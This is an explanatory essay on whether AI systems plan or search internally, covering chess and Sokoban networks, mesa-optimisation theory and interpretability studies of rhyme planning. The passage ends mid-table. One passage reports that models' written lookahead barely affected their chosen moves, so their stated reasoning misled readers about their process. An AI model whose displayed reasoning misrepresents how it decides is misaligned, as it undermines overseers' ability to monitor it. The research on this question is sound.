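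Classical planners show most clearly that a system's score does not reveal how it got its answers. Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems in the time allowed, but nobody doubts that it plans, because anyone can inspect its program, which was written to search for plans. A stored table of its correct answers would get the same score on those problems without planning.

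### Long software tasks

Language-model agents now also complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

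METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. In March 2026, it reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that the tasks behind the original trend all involved software engineering or research. In a January 2026 post on the limits of the method, one of its main developers at METR explained that a time horizon describes how much human work an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently, and that the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

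A time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans. PlanBench tests offline planning, whereas an agent working on software plans as it acts and can correct itself along the way. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. An agent that recovers well from mistakes could finish a 16-hour task while rarely planning more than a few steps ahead.

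Success on long tasks is evidence against the idea that agents merely reproduce stored plans, because a stored plan is unlikely to cover in detail what to do when an agent's own edit breaks something. But as with the repair agent described earlier, we can't tell from the finished program how the agent chose its actions.

### Looking at the process

To choose between such explanations, researchers have to examine more than the final answer. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, using a board game in which players try to place four pieces in a row. From each piece of reasoning, they extracted a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. On average, the models' deepest lines reached 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research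 had estimated 4 to 6 for people, but inferred this from their play because people's search trees cannot be observed.

The researchers then tested which parts of the tree predicted the move a model made. One formula used the whole tree, working back from the furthest positions and assuming that each player would choose the best move available. Another used only the position immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted moves better for every model they could analyse. Models that considered more candidate moves tended to win more often, but once the researchers allowed for the number of candidate moves, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often a model won.

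They also deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns, so the written reasoning did influence the choice. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in only 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered this rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

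In this game, the models wrote out sequences of future moves that had little effect on what they did. Someone reading their reasoning would have thought they used more lookahead than they did, and could not have detected the mistake from their win rate. The experiment covers only written lookahead, so the models may still have looked ahead in their activations. It also covers only one game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may solve formal planning problems quite differently.

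## Must a planner search, or can planning be learned in advance?

A chess program can choose a move by comparing thousands of continuations during the game, while a neural network can choose one with far less calculation, using what it learned from positions that another program had already analysed. Some people would say that only the chess program plans, even though at least one such network now plays fast games at grandmaster level against people. Its results show that playing well doesn't require a separate search program at run time. Whether these networks search internally is harder to settle, partly because people disagree about what counts as search.

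### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two ways of getting good answers. A direct optimiser works out its answer when the problem arrives. If x is the problem, A is the set of available answers and C(x, y) is the cost of giving answer y, it computes

y*(x) = argmin_{y ∈ A} C(x, y)

where "argmin" means the answer with the lowest cost. An amortised optimiser does most of its work beforehand. It starts with a collection D of problems paired with good solutions, and fits a function f to them by adjusting a set of numbers φ:

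φ* = argmin_φ (average of E(y, f_φ(x)) over the pairs (x, y) in D)

Here E measures how far the function's answer is from the stored solution. When a new problem x arrives, the system evaluates f_φ*(x) without comparing possible answers by their cost.

These formulas are close to ones that a commenter proposed. Millidge had written the distinction in terms of Bayesian inference, where the answer is an estimate of an unknown quantity θ. The commenter pointed out that the formula for direct optimisation compared a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over θ and the data, when it should have used the distribution of θ given the data. (For fixed data, the two versions differ by a constant, so the best estimate is the same.) The formula for amortised optimisation was more confusing, because the right-hand side defined φ while the left-hand side called the result θ. Other readers noticed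 that the post maximised a loss, which one would normally minimise.

Direct optimisation is slightly broader than explicit search, since a system might improve a single answer step by step without listing several. The usual examples are programs that search a tree of possible moves. With more time, these programs can look further ahead and may find moves unlike any they have played before. An amortised system needs much less computation to run, but its performance on a new problem depends on how well its function generalises from the solved ones.

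### A drive across town

In an imaginary town, 40 roads of equal length join 25 junctions in a five-by-five grid. An ambulance at the south-west corner must reach a hospital at the north-east corner, eight roads away, and has 70 shortest routes to choose from.

A simple search program works outwards from the ambulance. It repeatedly takes the nearest junction it hasn't dealt with and lists the roads that lead from it, which computer scientists call expanding a node. The hospital is the furthest junction, so the program expands the other 24 before it gets there.

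The alternative is a table that gives the next move for every combination of current junction and destination, which takes 25 × 24 = 600 entries. A complete search from each of the 25 destinations could fill it in, using 625 expansions in total. After that, the ambulance needs eight look-ups and no expansions. If look-ups took no computation and every trip were as long as this one, building the table would take less computation than searching on every trip once the ambulance had made 27 trips. A network could store the same information more compactly. If the routes in the table always go east or west first and then north or south, one short rule reproduces all 600 entries.

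Now suppose a burst pipe closes the road running north from the south-east corner. Only one of the 70 shortest routes uses that road, but it is the one in the table. The ambulance follows the southern edge of town east to the corner, where the driver finds the road north closed. If the driver goes back one junction and checks the table again, the direction listed there is still east. The search program, given the new map, expands 24 junctions as before and returns one of the other 69 routes.

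The search program adapts only because somebody updated its map, and with the old map it could also choose the blocked route. A learned system could also cope if its input included the closed roads and its training had covered enough closures. A plain table would need 24,000 more entries to cover every case of one closed road and about 468,000 more to cover every pair of closed roads, so a learned system would soon have to generalise instead of storing each case.

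### Defining an optimiser by its internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed a strict test for whether a system is an optimiser. A system qualifies if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar things for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents.

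By this definition, the ambulance's search program is an optimiser and the table is not, even when both produce the same route. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser either, because although it reliably keeps water in the bottle, the person who designed it did the optimising. The definition also generally excludes image classifiers, as well as plants, which on this account carry out heuristics that evolution selected. It excludes any model that just stores a separate answer for each input, too. In each case a process outside the system, such as training or natural selection, did the searching.

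Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They offered a toy model. Suppose that training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Producing a network that can apply x bits of its own at run time uses up f(x) of them. Training has to spread the rest over N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, whereas the network can apply all x bits to whichever situation it faces. Each situation therefore gets

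(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To see how this behaves, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best value of x is 5, which is under 1% of the total of 1,002.5 bits. With 100 kinds, the best value is 50, which is 40% of the total of 125. The more varied the task, the more it pays to have a network that searches for itself. The model rests on assumptions that its designers call questionable. They also discussed chess, where the best programs of the time relied on a tree search that people had written. They thought that a network trained to play chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

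Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the 2019 definition covers only one kind of optimisation, which he calls selection. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, in which each action has consequences and may change what it can do next. A thermostat is a simple controller, and a heat-seeking missile is a more sophisticated one, which might track its target and calculate a course by formula without comparing alternatives. Plants, on Demski's view, are like very complex thermostats, and achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. The 2019 definition excludes all of these if they do no internal search, although Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before they begin to search internally.

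Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls one real game and selects among thousands of imagined continuations to decide each move. In the town, driving the ambulance is a control problem, which the search program solves by selecting a route on a map and the table solves without selecting anything. Demski tries several definitions of the distinction, finds problems with each, and allows that "selection" and "control" may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system.

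### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far planning can be learned in advance. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, about 8,864 days of work for a single copy of Stockfish. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, each network rates every legal move in the current position and makes the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without considering the opponent's reply as a separate step.

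The table compares its results with those of Stockfish and two engines that learned by playing themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The rating is a standard measure of playing strength, the Elo score, from a tournament among these systems. A puzzle counts as solved only if the system finds the whole sequence of moves.

| System | Tree search at run time | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
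|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

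The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because people resign lost positions where a program would keep playing. Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The network had learned a function that worked on new positions, although it still fell well short of the engine used to train it.

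These networks also had a weakness in positions they were winning easily. In one game, a small network with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Both moves fell into the highest category of predicted winning chances, so the predictions gave no basis for choosing the faster one. The network also had no record of its earlier choice, so it might switch to a different way of winning on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks sometimes kept switching like this until they drew or even lost. The researchers fixed the problem by having Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

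The researchers describe the network as doing amortised planning, but also write that it "cannot explicitly plan ahead". The two descriptions are compatible if planning ahead means working through future moves at run time. Whether the network avoids explicit search is less clear, because it generates about 30 candidate moves, scores each one and chooses by the scores, which is explicit search one move deep. The researchers also trained a version that names a move directly, without rating each candidate. In tests with small networks, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version that rates moves. But the version that rates moves had far more data to learn from, and a further test with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that this explained the gap, so the result doesn't show that comparing moves helps.

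None of this shows whether the network learned an internal tree search, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested it might have to. One indirect test compared networks with different numbers of layers but the same total number of parameters. Those with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. A step-by-step search would need many layers, but so would many other calculations. A network with only two layers also did better than the one with four.

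### Look-ahead inside Leela

Researchers have to examine a chess network's activations to find out what it computes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines those of Leela's policy network, which proposes a move in a single forward pass. The network has 15 layers and processes each of the board's 64 squares as a language model processes a token, so researchers can study the activations for a particular square.

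They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that Leela failed, which left about 22,500. In a typical puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

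To test this causally, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into Leela's calculation for the original one, one square at a time. In one of the later layers, replacing the activations for the square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct move by enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the destination of the first move, no other square had nearly as large an effect.

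They also found a route by which this information reached the decision. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried it from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero lowered the odds enough to turn a 50% chance into 18% or less. The network has 360 heads and computes about 1.5 million such numbers for each position. A probe could also read the best third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

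This is good evidence that Leela's network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but not that the network compares that line of play with others. The experiments followed only the best line, and the squares of the opponent's reply were not especially important. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles where they expected look-ahead and don't claim that Leela uses it in every position.

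Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied its final move-choosing stage to the activations at each layer to see which move it would have played if the calculation had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, its choice was right at an intermediate layer but wrong at the end. The same signs of look-ahead were present, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects.

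Later layers were overriding the solution. In 87.3% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move (one that neither captures a piece nor gives check). When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract a bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. So Leela's look-ahead contributes to its choice without determining it, whereas a program that plays the best line it has found would play a forced checkmate once it discovered one.

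### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It demands foresight because a box pushed into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues used trial and error to train a network to play it. They gave the network no search program and no separate model of what its moves would do. But the network was recurrent, feeding its activations back into itself, and it ran several rounds of calculation before each move. Once trained, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

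In 2025, Bush and colleagues used probes to read from one of these agents' activations where it would later push the boxes. Changing this information changed what the agent did. They compared the way the plan formed to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sandmann and colleagues cite this research and later work by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence of planning that affects a network's behaviour.

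The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for learned search than Leela's policy network, because it can keep revising its plan before it acts. It is also hard to classify as either direct or amortised optimisation. Its training was entirely amortised, since trial and error adjusted the network to produce better moves, but it seems to have learned a procedure for working out a plan for each new puzzle.

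### Four possible signs of search

People have suggested several signs that a system is searching. One is that extra thinking time improves its performance. Among the cases above, extra time helped the Sokoban agent and Leela, whose rating rose from 2292 with the policy network alone to 2858 with 400 simulations per move. But a system can benefit from extra time without comparing options, for instance by following one long chain of consequences. A system can also search without benefiting from extra time, as the ambulance's program does once it has found a shortest route. And a network that performs the same number of steps for every input can't take extra time, so the test doesn't apply to it.

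Adapting to new situations is weaker evidence of search than it seems. The network that learned from Stockfish's estimates handled thousands of positions it had never seen without a tree search program, because the rules stayed the same. A better test would change something that had been constant throughout training, tell the system about the change, and see whether it adjusted its choices. If bishops moved like knights, a search program could play sensibly as soon as somebody edited its list of legal moves, but a network that had learned only ordinary chess would probably go on rating moves as before. Failing the test wouldn't prove that a system doesn't search, since it might be searching with an outdated model, like the ambulance's program with the old map.

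Representing alternatives seems closer to what people mean by search, but the network must also work out the consequences of more than one. Every policy network represents alternatives in at least a thin sense, because it gives a probability to each legal move. Sandmann and colleagues give an example in which Leela's preferred move changed from layer to layer, from queen moves to simple captures, then checks, a rook move, and finally a winning knight sacrifice. The researchers interpret this sequence as heuristics of increasing complexity, although it could also look like a player considering and rejecting ideas. To show that the network compares lines of play, they would need to find representations of what follows from the rejected moves, and then show that altering those representations changes the network's choice.

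The remaining sign, which is central to the 2019 definition, is that a system evaluates its options before choosing among them. Besides its policy output, Leela has a value output that estimates who will win from a position. In 97.0% of the puzzles where the policy lost the solution, the value output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A program that tried both moves and compared the resulting values would nearly always have picked the right one. The policy network didn't make that comparison, or at least didn't use it to choose its move.

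Taken literally, though, this sign is too easy to satisfy. A sampling loop that always takes the most probable token also chooses by scores, but few people would call that a search. Its scores are predictions of how a text continues, whereas the chess network's scores estimate how well each move will turn out. If we require only that scores estimate outcomes, the chess network still qualifies as a very shallow search, but it doesn't if we also require the system to work through later moves. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular network is one.

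### Search within a fixed number of layers

Millidge doubts that current networks contain powerful internal search, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no obvious way to explore branches. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that feed-forward networks, in which information passes through each layer once, can compute a very wide range of functions.

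Such a network could search for a route through the town using the formula that gave each arrangement of the blocks its distance from the finished tower. The hospital stays at 0, and every other junction starts with a very large number. At each layer, every other junction's number becomes one more than the smallest number among its neighbours. After eight layers, every junction has the correct distance, and the ambulance can simply drive towards the lowest neighbouring number. If the input includes the list of open roads, the same eight layers also find a way round the closure. The calculation never loops or branches, since it updates all the junctions at once, but it scores every option, and the scores determine the choice.

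A fixed number of layers therefore limits how far this kind of search can reach, but does not rule it out. A town with 50 junctions on each side would need 98 layers by the same method. But the example only shows that a network could search this way, and gives no reason to think that training produces such a calculation. A network could instead learn shortcuts that give the right answer for most towns.

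Another of Millidge's commenters argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they must do something close to search in each forward pass. The reply was that large-scale training could produce heuristics that lead to the same behaviour. Successful imitation alone can't settle this, for the same reasons that planning scores can't. Researchers would have to find out whether the model represents the outcomes of several options and chooses by comparing them. Experiments on language models have mostly tested for latent planning, which doesn't require comparing options.

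### Combining search with learning

Most strong systems use both methods. When Leela plays as a complete engine, its policy network guides which moves to explore, and its value output estimates how good the resulting positions are. The search explores promising moves more, and the engine plays the move it has explored most. In the town, a learned estimate of the distance from each junction to the hospital can cut the ambulance's search from 24 expansions to 8, if the program always expands the most promising junction. Closing the road raises this to 9 if the program tries the blocked route first.

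Leela's policy network trains on the number of times the search visited each move, so it learns to predict the results of search without carrying it out. The improved network then guides later searches. This makes it difficult to say which part of the engine does the planning, because the search compares alternatives but depends on suggestions the network learned from millions of earlier searches.

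People seem to combine the two as well. Millidge cites cognitive science research suggesting that people mostly rely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan ahead when a task is new and they can concentrate. An experienced ambulance driver may take the best route to the hospital without considering any other. If planning requires search at the time of acting, that driver isn't planning, although a new driver who studies a map and picks the same route is. Anyone who finds this odd will want a definition that includes amortised planning, though one could also accept it and say that the experienced driver no longer needs to plan.

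A commenter on Millidge's post describes a similar choice in language models. Suppose that developers have a reward model, a program that scores answers. They can search explicitly by having the language model write 16 answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Or they can use reinforcement learning to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, which moves the computation into training. The user might receive an equally good answer either way. But if the developers change the reward model, the explicit search adjusts immediately, whereas the trained model needs more training.

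A model can carry out a search in its chain of thought. Millidge regards chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation, and one reader reported that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in unfamiliar programming tasks when it wrote out a plan first. That observation is informal, and extra written steps can help without any search. A model that writes out a single solution step by step gets more computation but compares no alternatives. If it writes three possible repairs to a program, works out what each would break and chooses on that basis, it is searching explicitly, even though it learned in training which repairs to suggest. To count as search, the written comparison must affect the choice, and the four-in-a-row experiments showed that models can write out long lines of play that make almost no difference to the move they choose.

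## When does an internal trace of a later word count as a plan?

Researchers can often read a word from a language model's activations well before the model writes it. Under the strictest definition in use, such a trace counts as a plan only if it helps cause the later word and also changes the words in between to suit that word. Several groups have tested for planning by having models finish a rhyming couplet, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group concludes that even models with a billion parameters plan their rhymes, while another found the kind of planning it was looking for in only one of 14 models. The conflict comes mostly from what each group counts as a plan, and much less from what they observed.

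### Rabbit and habit

The couplet test comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this line by choosing "rabbit" at the start and building towards it. It could also write "His hunger was like a starving" and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Nainani and colleagues call this second process improvisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*.

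To find out which had happened, Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations down into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one concept, and researchers find features by training a separate network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few patterns out of many thousands. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the ending as well as the ending itself. They could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word such as "green", which didn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word.

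This is strong evidence of planning in the lines Lindsey and colleagues tested, but Maar and colleagues point out that it rests on a few persuasive examples from one private model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations at the last word of the first line. Later studies found that in most models this word, not the line break, controls the rhyme.

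### Why reading out a later word is not enough

Most earlier research on latent planning used probes or similar methods to decode later text from activations. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe can succeed when there is nothing to plan. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily learn to predict which number comes five places later, but the model only has to add two each time.

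A causal test excludes many internal traces of later words, but it still lets in some that few people would call planning. Hanna and Ameisen's example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was. The early representation meets the condition for forward planning because it causes a later word, but it doesn't meet the condition for backward planning because it doesn't affect the word in between.

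Hanna and Ameisen also tested a published claim to have found planning with a probe. Earlier researchers asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with the four most common animals, the probe did well on some models. On Llama-3-8B, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change.

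The model may have stored its choice at several positions, in which case replacing it at only one would have had little effect. But Hanna and Ameisen doubt that it planned, because nothing in the sentences led up to a particular animal. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many animals.

What a model computes to choose the next word may also happen to be useful later, because attention makes the result available at later positions. This differs from computing something for later use. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Wu and colleagues (2024) focused on representations that do not help predict the next token, which excludes these incidental cases.

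That restriction picks out different cases from Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It would admit the early representation of "Austin", which doesn't help the model choose "is". But it would exclude a model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", since the representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as the next word. Under Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, only the model that writes "an" is planning.

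### Suppressing a feature for the later word

Nainani and colleagues turned the rabbit experiment into a general test with two requirements. The first is future-token encoding, which means that a feature active at an early position must point towards a particular later word. Each feature f has an output direction w_f, and the network's last step, a matrix U, turns any such direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature encodes a later token y if

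y is among the K highest-scoring tokens in U w_f

where K is a small number such as 10.

The other requirement is precursor influence. To test for it, the researchers suppress the feature at the early position by subtracting a multiple of w_f from the activations, then let the model write the text again. The next token and at least one token between it and y must change, and y must disappear. If y disappears only when they suppress the feature at the position immediately before y, they classify the model as improvising.

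The researchers applied these two requirements to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line. No feature met both requirements. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Other active features responded to sounds such as "et" or to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". The researchers' working hypothesis is that these cues combined at the last moment to produce "habit".

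The same model sometimes planned when it wrote computer programs. In one task, it had to arrange a list of digits to form the largest possible number. Its solution began by sorting the list, which in Python means writing "digits" and then "sort". A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote "digits". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model started with a different variable, never sorted the list, and failed the tests.

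Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 of 60 programming tasks that the model had solved and improvisation in 11. They left the other 36 unclassified. They withheld a verdict if the later word already appeared in the prompt, because the model might only have been attending to it there, or if suppressing the feature produced nonsense. The base model, from which Google had made the instruction-tuned version, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

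### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested far more models, 23 in all, with between one billion and 32 billion parameters. They had another language model write 105 first lines for each of ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing". To push a model from one family towards another, they computed a steering vector:

s = 1.5 × (average activation for lines in the new family − average activation for lines in the original family)

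They took the activations at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and added s at the same position while the model wrote the second line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best.

In all but the weakest models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the original one. It also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line about a house built of "reddish brick", one model normally wrote that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain".

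To check whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme with "brick". If "And stood for years, enduring every" still leads to "trick" more often than chance, the line itself must favour that ending. Every model scored above chance, and lines written under steering did about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models and begins at one billion parameters or below.

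The models seem to have prepared a sound more than a word. The researchers also tried to steer two of the models that rhymed better between "night" and "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, much less than steering between families could. Haiku, by contrast, had features for the specific words "rabbit" and "habit".

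### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen ran a more tightly controlled test of backward planning, in which a model has to prepare only one word ahead. They gave models from the Qwen-3 family, which comes in several sizes, sentences like the one about the accountant, where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun the model has not yet written. The test used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects.

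The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and the models in between improved with size. The small models sometimes made errors even when they had the answer. In a similar task about counting animals, they calculated that one dog was left but then wrote "there are 1 dog".

Features for the coming noun influenced the article. When the researchers suppressed them, models became less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously got right. When the researchers multiplied the features by five in cases that models had got wrong, "an" became more likely. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not have this effect. Neither suppressing nor amplifying the noun features had much effect on "a", presumably because models write "a" by default.

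The feature for "accountant" seems to affect the score of "an" mainly through other features that govern the choice of article, rather than directly through a learned association. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that only the direct effect remained, most of the influence disappeared. They also point out that models show the same pattern with "is" and "are" before a number, and that "is 1" is hardly a word. This is their reply to the objection that "an accountant" is in effect a single long word, which a model could start correctly without planning.

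Maar and colleagues have further evidence on that point. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. Normally it answers that there "are 3". With a steering vector taken from questions whose answer is one, it wrote "is" in 93% of its answers and went on to "1" in 58%. To test whether the verb alone had led the model to "1", they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering. The model never continued with "1", so the vector must have affected the number too.

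In all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models, steering the answer to a question from, for example, "elephant" to "whale" also moved the article from "an" towards "a". Both groups conclude that models plan for short-range grammatical agreement. They disagree about how small a model can do this, but their prompts also differed. Maar and colleagues included two worked examples, one with each article, whereas Hanna and Ameisen included one example chosen at random.

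Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with couplets. Qwen-3 14B rhymed correctly in about 60% of 985 couplets. It showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it retrieved the sound it had to match. When the researchers suppressed the features for that sound and amplified those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They count this as forward planning.

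To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one the model had written normally and one it had written under steering. They then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have made that rhyme more likely, but it made no clear difference. The researchers found a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night", but these seem to prepare a short phrase rather than a whole line.

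### Swapping activations at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text the model keeps the information that decides the rhyme. They used activation patching, running a model on two prompts and copying activations from one run into the other. One prompt contains the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other ends that line with "fear" instead. If copying the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run makes the model write "and hoped that someone would appear", that position controls the rhyme. They used five such pairs, most of them near-synonyms, so that the sound changed more than the meaning.

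They tested 14 models from three families. The table gives some results from copying every layer's activations at one position. Each figure is the percentage of 100 completions that rhymed with the other prompt.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
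| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break mattered much. Yet probes could also read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, which apparently do not use it. Probes are unreliable evidence of planning because they can detect such unused information.

In Gemma-3-27B, control passes from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Changing the last word's activations works in the early layers but stops working around layer 30 of 62, where changing the line break's activations starts to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer mainly to five attention heads that move information between the two positions. Replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer had an effect of 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), and copying the output of those five heads had nine tenths of that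 effect. These estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

### How a model with no plan would score

A hypothetical model that improvises completely helps show what these tests establish. It writes any grammatical second line until it reaches the last word, then refers back to "fright" and picks a word that rhymes and fits.

Swapping "fright" for "fear" in this imaginary model's activations would change its rhyme, because the model attends back to that word when it picks a rhyme. Steering at the same position would also change the rhyme. The model would meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning, since a representation at the end of the first line causes the rhyme several words later. They describe Qwen-3 14B as finishing most couplets in much the same way.

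A model that chose its rhyme only on reaching the end of the second line of a couplet would fail the tests that concern the words before the rhyme. Suppressing a feature for the final word at the start of that line would have no effect, because the feature would not be active yet. If the first line and the final word were deleted, the remaining words would favour the right rhyme no more than chance.

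The influence of a rhyme word already in the prompt is poor evidence of a plan. In a network's first layers, the activations at "fright" encode little more than the word itself, so replacing them with those for "fear" is much like editing the prompt, which would be expected to change the rhyme even without a plan. Several of Ma and Rui's sample completions come from swaps in the first three layers.

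Influence at the line break is more interesting because a line break has no sound of its own, so any information there about "-ight" must have come from elsewhere, before the model needed it. But suppose the imaginary model copies the sound of "fright" to the line break, doesn't use it for the next seven words, and reads it from there when it picks a rhyme. Patching would show a strong effect at the line break even though the model still improvises. Ma and Rui's test doesn't rule this out, because it scores only the rhyme. Their prompts also supply the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which leaves the model fewer words in which to prepare for the rhyme. Ma and Rui acknowledge that further experiments would have to show whether the model reads this information in normal use or responds to it only when researchers insert it.

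### Why the verdicts differ

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Researchers | Models | Where they intervened | What they checked | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | The ending and the words before it | Plans |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Wherever a feature for the later word was active | The next word, the words between and the later word | Improvises |
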